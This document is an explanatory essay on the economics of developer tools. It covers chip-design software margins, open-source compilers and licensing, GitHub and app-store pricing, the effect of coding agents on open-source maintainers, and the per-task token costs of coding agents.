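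### Why chip-design software stayed profitable

Engineers can't draw billions of transistors by hand, so they describe what a chip should do in a specialised language. Design software turns the description into a circuit, arranges the parts, and checks that the result will work and that a factory can make it. The two largest sellers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence. In 2024 Cadence had revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating margin of about 29%. Synopsys had about $6.1 billion and 22% in its financial year to October 2024. Those margins are after each company spent about a third of its revenue on research and development. Synopsys's later results are harder to compare because in 2025 it bought Ansys, which makes engineering-simulation software, for about $35 billion.

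Chip companies pay for design tools mainly to avoid mistakes. The masks that a factory uses to print an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars, and manufacturing takes months. A serious error can mean new masks and a missed product launch. Suppose a cheaper tool saves a company $5 million a year but raises the risk of a failed chip by five percentage points, and a failure costs $200 million. The added expected loss is $10 million, so the company should keep the expensive tool.

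Chip manufacturers such as TSMC add another barrier. Each manufacturing process has its own design rules and models of how the transistors behave, and the manufacturer certifies the tools that handle them accurately. The established sellers start working with the manufacturer years before a new process is ready. A newcomer needs the same help, but the manufacturer has little reason to assign engineers to a tool without customers, and few customers will risk an expensive chip on an uncertified tool.

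Proprietary formats also make it harder to switch suppliers, though less than one might expect. Chip companies have years of scripts written for particular tools, and factories write some of their rules in a language owned by one supplier. But the industry has open standards for describing circuits and exchanging finished layouts, so many companies use Synopsys for one step and Cadence for another.

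The remaining protection is the small number of sellers. Siemens, which bought Mentor Graphics in 2017, is the third big seller, and the leaders have bought many smaller rivals, including Magma, which Synopsys acquired in 2012 for about $500 million. Volunteers have produced free tools that can design working chips, mostly for older processes. Matching the leaders on the newest processes would take much more money and the factories' cooperation, and there are far fewer chip designers than programmers to share the cost.

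Even these companies take in little compared with their customers. In 2024, Synopsys and Cadence together had revenue equal to about 1.7% of the roughly $630 billion in chips sold worldwide.

### What a seller needs to keep its margin

These cases suggest a rule for the most that a seller can charge a customer each year:

p = a + d + s + r

Here a is the price of the best alternative, and d is how much more useful the seller's tool is. The cost of switching, spread over the years the customer would use the alternative, is s, and r is the expected cost of the extra errors the alternative would cause. With N customers, a cost c to serve each one, and fixed costs of F a year, the seller makes money only if

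N × (p − c) > F

When an editor has a free rival, a is zero. If d is $60, s is $20 and r is negligible, the seller can charge up to $80. At that price, with 200,000 customers, fixed costs of $10 million and c close to zero, it earns $6 million a year. If the free rival improves until d is $10, the most the seller can charge falls to $30, and it loses $4 million a year even if every customer stays.

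N-Brain, a small company that made a code editor called Una, ran into this problem. Its president, John De Goes, said the personal edition rivalled editors that sold for $100 to $400, but in 2008 N-Brain gave it away. *Open Source Impact on Tools* (Taft, 2008) quotes him as saying that open source had killed the market and that small improvements on free tools don't sell. N-Brain still charged for an edition that let several people edit the same code at once, which he said no free tool did nearly as well. Mike Milinkovich, who ran the foundation behind the free IDE Eclipse, replied that selling tools had always been hard and that open source had nothing to do with it. His job gave him a reason to say so, but he was right that a seller has to keep d high whatever its rivals charge, though failing to do so does much more harm when rivals are free.

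High switching costs are not enough to sustain a tools business, because they don't attract new customers. CodeGear's customers kept paying because they had years of programs in Delphi, its version of Pascal, and rewriting them would have been expensive. People starting new projects had no such reason to choose Delphi. A buyer of CodeGear could therefore expect the number of customers to shrink, which helps to explain the company's low price.

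Preventing errors doesn't guarantee a good business either. Agitar, which sold software for testing Java programs and had backing from leading venture capital firms, shut down in 2008 after five and a half years. Its former chief executive wrote that it could have become a small profitable company but not a hugely valuable one. He didn't say why the market was so small. One likely reason is that a company can usually fix a fault in ordinary software with an update, so r is far lower than for a chip.

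After it moved into project-management software, Borland also had customers with budgets, which a seller needs. That business had revenue of $32.4 million in the first quarter of 2008, but a year later Micro Focus bought all of Borland for little more than $100 million. Borland sold to the same kind of customer as Rational, but by then IBM owned Rational and could sell its tools along with the rest of IBM's products.

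Ideally for a toolmaker, the owner of the platform it depends on has no competing tool to promote. TSMC makes its money from manufacturing chips and gains when several good design tools work with its factories. Borland, by contrast, depended on Windows, and Microsoft sold rival compilers.

Cadence's strong position didn't protect it from bad contracts. It used to record much of the revenue from multi-year licences as soon as customers signed. In 2008 customers put off new deals, revenue fell from about $1.6 billion to $1.0 billion, and Cadence lost about $1.9 billion, much of it in write-downs. It then began spreading the revenue over the life of each contract, and its annual revenue didn't pass the 2007 level until 2015.

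JetBrains already had subscriptions, loyal users and large corporate customers when it made its loss. Its weakness is that it charges for each person who uses an editor, and a programmer who hands most of the work to an agent may no longer need one. Companies that sell coding agents by the seat face the same risk if their customers employ fewer programmers.

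## Open-source toolchains and the gains they passed to users

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Nobody can charge much for copies, because any user may give them away. Even so, most of the compilers programmers use today are open source, and large companies pay for much of the work on them.

### Why customers want the source code

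The switching costs that protect a toolmaker put its customers at risk. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on programs in a language that has only one compiler. A year later the bank wants to move to a new type of computer, and the compiler's vendor could adapt it for $20,000. Nobody else has the source code, so the vendor can demand almost any price below the $1 million cost of rewriting the programs. A cautious bank will foresee this and avoid the language, however good the compiler is.

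Economists call this the hold-up problem. Schwarz and Takhteyev (2009), in *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions*, argue that it explains where open source succeeds. A contract can't easily prevent hold-up, because neither side knows in advance which changes the customer will need. With the source code, the bank could hire any competent programmer to make the changes.

A company that fears hold-up may write its own tool. It would struggle to sell the tool without the source code, since other companies have the same fear, but it loses little by sharing the code and gains other people's improvements. Schwarz and Takhteyev therefore expect open source to do best where users build a lot on top of the software and need unusual changes. In 2009 the ten most popular programming languages all had open-source implementations, while none of the ten most popular computer games was open source.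 Someone who buys a game loses little if the studio stops updating it. But the comparison also fits the simpler explanation that people who use programming languages can fix them, while most people who play games can't.

### Why programmers and companies do the work

Programmers often contribute to open-source projects without pay. Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, argued that self-interest explains much of this work. A programmer may fix a bug that gets in the way of their own job, and the work may later bring them respect, a job offer or an investor. These later rewards are larger when outsiders can see who did what, and in an open project they can read every line of code. Programmers who want to impress their peers also choose to work on software that other programmers use, which helps explain why volunteers wrote compilers and neglected manuals.

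One of their three case studies was Apache, a program that delivers web pages. Its founders ran websites and needed to fix the software they were using. Apache's share of public web servers rose from 31% in April 1996 to 55% in September 1999, and companies such as IBM hired many of its contributors. But all three projects succeeded, so they can't show how often contributors benefit.

Schwarz and Takhteyev object that aspiring novelists also need to show publishers what they can do, yet this hasn't produced an abundance of free literature. They think career rewards help explain why people contribute, but not why customers prefer the result to a commercial product. Many contributors were also no longer volunteers by then. Schwarz and Takhteyev cite an estimate that employees of five companies made 32% of the changes in one release of Linux.

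Companies release code to help sell a complementary product, which is also why computer makers gave away compilers. Lerner and Tirole thought a company far behind the market leader would be especially tempted, because it has little profit to give up. But competitors can use the code too, and each company would rather let the others pay for it. Lerner and Tirole expected corporate funding to stay limited unless the companies that benefited could organise a consortium.

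*Labor Competition and Open Innovation* (2024) notes that employees who contribute to open-source projects can learn from people outside the company and build a public résumé. These benefits may help an employer recruit them, but the public résumé also makes them easier for competitors to find.

### GCC, Eclipse and LLVM

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, wanted to improve the software for a printer, but Xerox refused to release the source code. He later started GNU, a project to write a free operating system, and released its C compiler, GCC, in 1987. GCC's licence, the General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer the source code on the same terms. A chip company that adapts GCC to its own chips therefore can't keep its changes secret if it distributes the result.

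Michael Tiemann, John Gilmore and David Henkel-Wallace founded Cygnus in 1989 to sell support for free software, and its customers came to include the leading microprocessor companies, according to Tiemann's *Future of Cygnus Solutions* (1999). Cygnus adapted the GNU tools to many kinds of chip. The IT History Society's *Cygnus Solutions Inc* (2015) adds that the company sometimes worked under non-disclosure agreements, producing tools that manufacturers needed to start up a new chip.

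If writing a new compiler takes 18 person-years, as IBM's first FORTRAN compiler did, and adapting GCC takes two, a chip company that adapts GCC saves $2.4 million at $150,000 per person-year. Cygnus couldn't collect most of that saving in fees, because anyone who understood GCC could offer to do the same work. Its only advantage was that its staff maintained several of the GNU tools and knew them unusually well.

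Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, bought Cygnus in 1999 for $697 million, according to the online biography *Michael Tiemann*. Red Hat paid in its own shares near the top of the dot-com boom, so the price is a poor measure of what Cygnus had earned from GCC. Lerner and Tirole put Red Hat's market value at $17 billion that December, and its shares lost more than 90% of their value over the next two years. Red Hat recovered by selling subscriptions to tested and supported versions of Linux, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Few other open-source companies have done nearly as well.

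IBM released the Eclipse IDE in November 2001 and valued the donated code at $40 million. It wanted more programmers to write in Java because it sold WebSphere, a Java platform. At first, IBM's competitors hesitated to build on a tool that IBM controlled. Netscape had met similar distrust after it released part of its browser's code in 1998. It received only about two dozen postings from outside developers. Lerner and Tirole suggested that a company may be unable to convince outsiders that it will keep the code open.

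In 2004 IBM handed Eclipse to an independent foundation. BEA, whose server software competed with IBM's WebSphere, joined the following year, so IBM had in effect created the kind of consortium that Lerner and Tirole thought necessary. Borland also joined and rebuilt its Java IDE on Eclipse. This saved Borland the cost of maintaining its own editor, but left it with fewer features that customers couldn't get for free.

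LLVM began in 2000 as a research project at the University of Illinois. Apple hired its creator, Chris Lattner, in 2005. Apple wanted to build parts of a compiler into its own IDE, which was difficult with GCC for technical reasons and because of the GPL. LLVM's permissive licence lets companies use it in closed products without sharing their changes. In 2007 Apple released Clang, an LLVM-based compiler for C and related languages, and in 2013 it dropped GCC from its IDE.

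Apple doesn't publish what it spends on LLVM. If it employed 50 engineers at $300,000 each, the cost would be $15 million a year, or about 7 cents for each iPhone sold. Even a tiny improvement in iPhone apps could justify that. Apple's competitors also benefit. Google compiles Chrome with Clang, AMD builds its GPU compilers on LLVM, and Nvidia does the same for CUDA. LLVM's permissive licence let Nvidia use shared work in a product that helps keep its customers from leaving.

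### What the $8.8 trillion estimate measures

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou made the best-known estimate of what open-source software is worth, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They measured the size of widely used programs, calculated how much work it would take to write them again, and priced that work at programmers' wages. They estimated that replacing each program once would cost $4.15 billion, which they call the supply-side value.

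*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates demand-side value by counting the firms that use each program. Part of the data came from scraping websites to see what software they run, according to Tidelift, a company that sells support for open source. The paper then assumes that every firm would have to write its own copy of everything it uses, as heise online's *Harvard study* explains. It estimates that this would cost $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on whether the programmers earn Indian or American wages.

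The demand-side value is about 2,100 times the supply-side value because it counts the cost of writing the same software once for every firm that uses it. A library that would cost $600,000 to write and is used by 2,000 firms adds $600,000 to the supply-side value and $1.2 billion to the demand-side value. If the library disappeared, though, one company could write a replacement and sell it to those firms for $2,000 each, which would total at most $4 million, since some would do without. The $8.8 trillion demand-side value assumes that firms could neither share software nor buy it, so it is an upper-end estimate of what they would lose, not income that anybody received.

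The estimate also leads to a misleading comparison, quoted in The Stack, that firms "would need to spend 3.5 times more on software" without open source. Firms' software spending is annual, while the $8.8 trillion is the one-time cost of writing the programs, so the multiple would apply to only one year. The Linux Foundation, which has an interest in a high figure, sponsored the research. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, called the paper fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts. Replacement cost can also understate the benefit, because a firm may gain far more from a program than it would pay to rewrite it.

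The finding about who wrote the code is less sensitive to these problems. About 3,000 programmers, 5% of the contributors in the data, produced 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value. Their code averages about $1.3 million per programmer at replacement cost and $2.8 billion on the demand side. A well-paid programmer might earn roughly $1.3 million over several years, so salaries and good jobs could plausibly have repaid many of them for the work itself, but none could have charged anything close to $2.8 billion.

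### Cloud hosting and the licence changes

Some companies wrote open-source software and planned to profit by running it for customers. Cloud companies could use the same code to sell the same service. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for a hosted database. The servers cost the cloud company $40, but the company that writes the database has to rent them from the cloud company for $60, which leaves it $40 to pay its programmers. If the cloud company cuts its price to $70, it still keeps $30, but the database company has to match that price and has only $10 left. Most customers also already have contracts with a cloud company, so they can add its database in a few clicks.

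Several database and infrastructure companies responded by changing their licences. In 2018 MongoDB adopted one that requires anyone selling its database as a service to release the source code of the whole service, including the software that manages it. Elastic, which makes a search engine, restricted commercial hosting of its software in 2021. HashiCorp, whose Terraform tool sets up cloud servers, barred the use of its code in competing products in 2023, and Redis, another database company, introduced similar restrictions in 2024.

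A new licence applies only to new versions, so competitors can continue developing the last open one. Amazon did this with Elastic's search engine, under the name OpenSearch. Other companies started OpenTofu from Terraform and Valkey from Redis. Elastic and Redis now offer an open-source licence again as an option. For customers, a licence change resembles the hold-up that open source was supposed to prevent, but the right to continue from the old code limits the damage.

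The new licences may have helped these companies negotiate with cloud companies, but the effect on profits is hard to isolate. MongoDB's revenue reached about $2 billion in its financial year to January 2025, mostly from its own hosted service, but the company was already growing quickly before it changed its licence. IBM agreed in 2024 to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion. GCC and LLVM couldn't easily make the same licence change, because no single company owns all of their code.

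### Public code as training data

AI coding tools also depend on open source for training data. GitHub and OpenAI built Copilot, a paid service that suggests code, using a model trained on billions of lines of public code, including all available public repositories on GitHub. Most open-source licences let people use the code for free but require them to keep the author's name and the licence with any copy. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code nearly word for word without the author's name or the licence.

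The programmers relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing an author's name or copyright notice from a work. On September 16, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained such notices and doesn't remove them from an existing copy. The digital-rights group EFF had filed a brief supporting that outcome. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) wrote for the group that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

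The ruling doesn't settle whether companies may train models on open-source code. The programmers also argued that the defendants broke the law in how they handled the code going into the model. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Other programmers could still raise the argument in a new case.

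Two claims for breach of contract remain in the programmers' complaint, but they are probably worth less than claims under the copyright statute, which provides at least $2,500 for each violation even if the victim can't prove a loss. Someone suing for breach of contract normally has to show how much money they lost, which is difficult for a person who gave the code away. For now, AI companies can train on most public code without paying its authors.

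### What happens if agents do the reading

A person who asks an agent to build a website may never learn which packages it used, read their documentation or find out who wrote them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how this could affect the supply of free software, using "vibe coding" to mean letting an agent choose and assemble the packages.

In the model, developers put effort into creating a package before they know how good it will be. They then share it if they expect enough users to make documenting and maintaining it worthwhile. Developers get some reward, such as reputation, a job lead or a sale, from each user who deals with the package directly, but none from users who go through an agent. Agents also make software less work to write, which encourages developers to start more projects. The result depends on whether this effect outweighs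 the lost rewards.

Suppose agents handle 70% of use. By the model's estimate, development costs fall by about 12%, but the reward per user falls by 70%. The number of shared packages then also falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred parameter values, its equations for users' benefit reduce to

B = r^0.75 × (1 − v)^(−0.375)

where B is users' benefit compared with a world without agents, v is the share of use that goes through agents, and r is the reward per user as a fraction of its old level. If v is 0.7 and r is 0.3, B is about 0.64. Users end up 36% worse off, even though the agents themselves help them.

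This result depends heavily on the assumption that agent users bring developers no reward. Suppose half of the reward comes from salaries, grants or company contracts that don't depend on who reads the documentation. Then r is 0.65 and B is about 1.14, so users gain 14% from agents even though the number of shared packages falls by 35%. Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward can fall by only about 11% before developers start fewer projects. By the same equations, it can fall by 45% before users are worse off. Users can still benefit after losing many packages if agents make the rest much easier to use.

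The model also keeps the cost of documenting and maintaining a package fixed. If agents halved that cost, the original loss to users would shrink from 36% to about 17%. But agents can also create work for maintainers. Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk. Some of the model's numbers are also uncertain. The estimate of how easily one package can replace another comes from research on video games.

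The best real example is Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. The company behind it advertises paid designs in the documentation. Tailwind's creator reported that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Revenue fell twice as much as traffic, so fewer visits probably don't explain the whole loss. Agents can also produce designs like the ones the company sells. The evidence that AI reduces public discussion among programmers is firmer. One study that Koren and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT cut activity on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

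Toolchains such as LLVM are much less exposed than Tailwind, because Apple and other companies pay engineers to work on them for reasons unrelated to website traffic. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. That is nearly twice Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's estimate of what it would cost to write the most widely used code once, though the two estimates cover different sets of projects. These contributions are spread unevenly, and a package can be essential to thousands of companies even if none of them employs its author.

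Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with the developers whose packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already keep enough records to make this possible. If developers had no other income, each user who works through an agent would have to bring in at least 84% as much revenue as a direct user for as many new projects to start as before. If only one AI company paid, its costs would rise while its competitors' agents used the same packages for free. Some AI labs have instead bought the companies behind open-source tools that the labs depend on.

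## Code hosting, app stores and other developer platforms

Git, the program most teams use to track changes to their code, is open source, and nobody has made much money by selling it. GitHub, a website that stores Git projects, sold for $7.5 billion in 2018. Part of GitHub's value to its users comes from the other people on it, which a free copy of the software doesn't provide.

### Why a platform can charge more than a tool

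A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more useful to the others. Suppose a free code-hosting site has 30 million users. Storing code there is worth $20 a year to a programmer, and every million other users add $1, because some of them will report bugs or contribute fixes. The site is then worth $50 a year. A new rival with identical software and no users is worth only $20, so it would have to pay each programmer $30 a year to switch. If everyone moved together, they would all be as well off as before, but a programmer who moved first would lose $30 a year until others followed.

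App stores have a network effect because phone owners want the phone with the most apps, and developers write for the phone with the most owners.

A much better rival can draw users away from a platform despite its network effects. SourceForge was the leading host for open-source projects in the early 2000s, but programmers left it for GitHub. They could keep their SourceForge accounts while using GitHub, so they could move one project at a time.

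Leaving a code-hosting platform takes work. The code itself is easy to move, since a normal copy of a Git project includes its whole history, but a company would also have to move years of discussion, its rules about who may change what, and its automated tests. Platform owners can charge for storage, collaboration tools, access to customers, or running code.

### GitHub, from free hosting to metered computing

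Linus Torvalds wrote Git for Linux, whose many maintainers work in an unusually decentralised way. Most teams want one central copy of their code, which is hard to keep available to thousands of people. Martí recalls in *Git at any scale* that GitHub launched in 2008 with the tagline "Git repository hosting: no longer a pain in the ass."

GitHub hosted public projects for free and charged for private ones. The public projects attracted programmers, who then wanted to use GitHub at work. A company with 500 programmers on the enterprise plan, at $21 a month each, pays $126,000 a year. In 2019, after Microsoft bought it, GitHub made small private projects free. In 2020 it made private projects free for teams of any size and cut the basic team plan from $9 to $4 a month per person.

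GitHub also charges for running code. Its Actions service, launched in 2018, can automatically test each change a programmer submits. Public projects used 11.5 billion minutes of Actions for free in 2025. GitHub (2025) valued this usage at about $184 million, or 1.6 cents a minute, though it presumably cost GitHub less to provide.

In December 2025 GitHub announced that it would cut the price of Actions on its own computers by up to 39%. It also planned to charge $0.002 a minute for jobs that customers ran on their own machines, because it still had to schedule and coordinate them. GitHub estimated that only about 0.6% of customers would pay more, typically around $13, but a customer running 10 million minutes a month on its own machines would have paid $20,000 a month for the new charge. Customers objected, and GitHub postponed the charge but kept the price cut. GitHub is limited in what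 it can charge customers who own their machines because they can use another scheduler, such as the open-source Jenkins.

### What Microsoft got for $7.5 billion

Microsoft paid about $270 for each of GitHub's 28 million users, most of whom paid GitHub nothing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put GitHub's annualized revenue at $1 billion in 2022 and $2 billion in 2024. If a quarter of that $2 billion were profit, Microsoft would earn $500 million a year, just under 7% of the purchase price. That would be a modest return after six years of growth, so the case for the purchase rests partly on gains elsewhere in Microsoft.

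GitHub gives Microsoft a sales channel for Copilot, which it can offer to companies that already keep their code there. According to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026), enterprise customers have been able to use all of Copilot's features without a separate subscription since October 2026, and they pay for what they use.

Microsoft was already the most active organisation on GitHub, and buying the site also removed the risk that a rival such as Google would buy it and change the terms.

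The benefit to Azure is harder to judge. Azure's share of GitHub's load rose from 12% in May 2026 to about 58% in August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. But hosting GitHub brings Microsoft no outside revenue and uses computers that Azure could rent to someone else. As with Visual Studio Code, Azure gains only if GitHub leads customers to run their finished programs there. Microsoft has also reportedly turned to Amazon for help with GitHub's growing load (Okemwa, 2026, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon*).

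### App stores and the price of reaching customers

Apple gives away Xcode, its IDE for iPhone apps, and charges developers $99 a year to distribute their apps. It earns far more from commission. In the United States its standard rate on digital purchases inside apps is 30%, or 15% for developers who earn up to $1 million a year. Sales of physical goods and income from advertising are exempt.

A toolmaker has to set a price before it knows what its customers will do with the tool. Borland charged $49.95 for Turbo Pascal whether or not the buyer wrote a successful program. Apple instead takes a commission, so it collects little from a failed app and up to $3 million from one that sells $10 million worth of digital goods. Apple can demand this commission because iPhone owners in the United States have almost no other way to install apps.

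Courts have done more than competitors to reduce app store commissions. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020, and a judge later ordered Apple to let developers link to other payment methods. Apple allowed the links but charged 27% or 12% on the resulting purchases, according to reports collected in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (Tsai, 2026). In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred the fee. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but allowed Apple to seek a smaller commission.

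The fee on links matters because outside payment has its own costs. If processing a card payment costs 3%, a developer keeps the following from a $10 sale in the United States:

| How the customer pays | Larger developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the app, at 30% or 15% | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| Through a link, at the earlier 27% or 12% | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| Through a link, with no commission | $9.70 | $9.70 |
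| Through a link, at 15% for everyone | $8.20 | $8.20 |

A link therefore saved developers nothing under the earlier rates. Links carried no Apple commission as of mid-November 2026, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). Some customers give up when an app sends them to a website, but a larger developer still earns more than it would through in-app purchases if over 72% of the customers it sends there complete the purchase, while a small developer needs 88%.

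Small developers' incentive to use links may not last. Apple proposed a 15% commission in August, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. If that rate applied to everyone, small developers would again have no reason to use links. The Supreme Court has agreed to review the contempt finding (Constantin, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, 2026), and arguments are set for January 11, according to Indie Tooling. Meanwhile, Apple must defend its rates in the lower court (MacDailyNews, *U.S. Supreme Court clears path for App Store commission showdown*, 2026).

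Apple charges separate fees in the European Union, where the law requires it to allow rival stores. For years, Google also charged 30% or 15% on Android. In November 2025, Google and Epic proposed a settlement that would cap most fees at 9% or 20%, depending on the purchase.

### Docker and the missing servers

Docker packs a program, along with everything it needs to run, into a "container" so that it behaves the same on a programmer's laptop and a server. A small hosting company called dotCloud released Docker as open source in 2013. The software became so popular that dotCloud renamed itself Docker, and by 2015 investors valued the company at about $1 billion.

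Large companies were willing to pay to run thousands of containers reliably. That required servers, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had, and a program to decide which server each container runs on. Google released such a program, Kubernetes, as open source in 2014, and it beat Docker's competing program, Swarm. Docker had also helped turn its container format into an open standard, so customers could run containers without any Docker software. Docker therefore lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, in this case the servers and control over what ran on them.

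Docker had a platform, Docker Hub, where people share ready-made containers. But anyone could copy a public container to another site, and Docker had to pay for the storage and downloads. In 2019 it sold its enterprise business to Mirantis.

Docker recovered partly by charging for its desktop program, and in 2022 investors valued the company at $2.1 billion. From 2021 it required larger companies to buy subscriptions, which started at $5 a month per person. At that price, a company with 1,000 programmers and a $20 million annual cloud bill would pay Docker $60,000 a year, or 0.3% of its cloud bill.

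### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Joel Spolsky, who wrote the essay on commoditizing complements, founded Stack Overflow with Jeff Atwood in 2008. Programmers asked questions there, others answered for free, and votes moved the best answers to the top. The investment company Prosus bought it for $1.8 billion in 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared.

The site received around 200,000 new questions a month at its peak, but only a few thousand by the end of 2025. The number had been falling slowly for years before ChatGPT, and many newcomers complained that moderators closed their questions, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. But it became much steeper once people could get answers from AI in seconds.

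A network effect can accelerate a decline. As Stack Overflow gets fewer questions, experts have less reason to visit, so the remaining questions wait longer for an answer and more people turn to AI. Stack Overflow also lacked exclusive control of its archive, because contributors had licensed their answers for reuse and the company published copies of the whole collection. It has since signed data deals with Google and OpenAI, but the archive will lose value if nobody adds answers about new tools.

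### Agents as GitHub's heaviest users

Unlike a question site, a code host can get busier when agents write code. Programmers upload changes in pushes and use pull requests to propose adding them to a project. In the year to September 2026, GitHub recorded 17.9 billion pushes, more than in the previous two years combined. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

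Commit counts are a less reliable guide. GitHub reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, while EconoTimes gives 7.38 billion for September and 34.3 billion for the year. Monthly totals of no more than 2.9 billion, and far fewer in the earlier months, could not add up to 34.3 billion, so GitHub must be counting commits in two different ways.

Demand for testing has grown as well. GitHub Actions ran for about 500 million minutes a week in 2023, 1 billion in 2025, and 2.1 billion in one week of early 2026, according to *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026). In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February it had decided it needed to design for a thirtyfold increase (GitHub, 2026). Even so, the site had an outage of nearly eight hours on August 17 because part of a data centre failed to cope with a new peak in traffic.

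GitHub doesn't automatically earn more when people and agents use it more. A company with 100 people on the enterprise plan pays $2,100 a month whether they and their agents make a thousand commits or a million. Charges for computing do rise with use, and GitHub has extended them. Since June 2026, Copilot's automatic code reviews have counted towards a customer's Actions minutes, a change GitHub (2026) announced in April. But prices for computing have fallen. If GitHub sells twice as many minutes at 39% less, its revenue from them rises by only 22%, while it has to provide twice the computing.

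### Do agents still need everyone in one place?

Several companies are betting that coding agents will need an alternative to GitHub. Rickard, in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, predicts that agents won't record their work on GitHub, arguing that every step they take should be saved. Martí points out that agents create vast numbers of small projects and abandon most of them, while GitHub's storage system keeps at least three synchronised copies of each. Cursor's system keeps a log of changes in cheap cloud storage and rebuilds the working copy when someone needs it. Rickard is building a rival to GitHub, and Martí works for Cursor, which launched its own hosting service on the day of GitHub's August outage (SiliconANGLE, *Cursor launches Origin code hosting service to compete with GitHub*, 2026). *How version control will evolve for the agent boom*, from the start-up Entire, makes a similar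 case but concedes the "sheer weight" of Git's ecosystem lock-in.

Agents could weaken the network effect by writing small functions themselves, which reduces the need for strangers' packages, and by doing much of the tedious work of moving a project to another host. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, has already announced that he will move his terminal program Ghostty off GitHub because of the outages, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*.

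There is little sign so far that people have stopped working together on GitHub. Pushes and pull requests from one country to public projects in another grew by 16% in the first quarter of 2026 (GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*). Figures in EconoTimes imply that pull requests not first drafted by an agent rose from about 90 million in March to perhaps 150 million in September, if the agents' share was only slightly above 40%. But people may have used AI for many of those too, and a cross-border contribution may come from an agent whose owner never speaks to the project's maintainers.

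GitHub could become more useful and still lose some of its power to charge. In the earlier example, hosting was worth $20 a year to a programmer and the presence of other users was worth $30. Suppose agents triple the value of hosting to $60 and cut the value of the other users to $10. The site is now worth $70 instead of $50, but a rival with equally good hosting is only $10 behind, down from $30. GitHub would then compete mainly on the price and reliability of its computing, and more of the money would go to whoever owns the servers.

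Outside developers never mattered much to companies with private code. These companies stay on GitHub because moving is expensive and risky, and a coding agent can reduce the cost more easily than the risk. GitHub's prices offer some evidence of how much it can charge them. The $0.002-a-minute charge it postponed was the closest it had to a pure platform fee, since customers were supplying the computers.

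## Coding-agent companies that resell other firms' models

A company that resells another firm's model pays its supplier every time a customer uses the product. It can therefore lose money on customers who use the product all day, which was never a concern for sellers of editors and compilers.

### What one request costs

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a login page. The harness adds its own instructions, a list of available commands and some of the project's files to the request, then sends it all to the model. The model can't open files or run tests itself, so it replies with a command, such as a search for the login code. The harness runs the command and sends back the result. They repeat this until the model replies with an answer for the programmer instead of another command.

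The model keeps no memory between steps, so each one has to include the whole conversation so far. If the first message is 20,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000, then over 30 steps the model reads

30 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,470,000 tokens

although the conversation itself is only about 80,000 tokens long. A 60-step task takes 4.7 million tokens, more than three times as many.

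Model makers reduce this cost by storing text they have already processed and charging less to reread it, often about a tenth of the normal price. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million tokens of stored input and $25 per million tokens of output. If it writes 500 tokens at each step, the 30-step task costs about $1.46, nearly half of it for rereading stored text. Without the discount, the input alone would cost $7.35.

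Failed attempts cost money too. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the programmer retries until it does, the average cost per finished task rises from $1.46 to $2.43. A failed test within a successful attempt also adds to the cost, because the model re-reads the error message at every later step.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Amplifying's *Cursor*, a profile of the coding-agent company, includes results from June 2026 for 358 programming tasks. The models below all ran in Cursor's harness. They have newer successors, but their differences in cost are still informative.

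| Model | Maker | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 62.9 | 1.4 million | $0.07 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | Cursor | 62.9 | 1.6 million | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 61.2 | 1.5 million | $1.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.8 | 1.5 million | $1.61 |

At list prices, the most expensive model cost 23 times as much per task as the cheapest, though the models used similar numbers of tokens. The $1.47 for Opus is close to what a reseller without a discount would pay Anthropic. The $0.07 is based on the price Cursor set for its own model, which may cost more or less than that to run.

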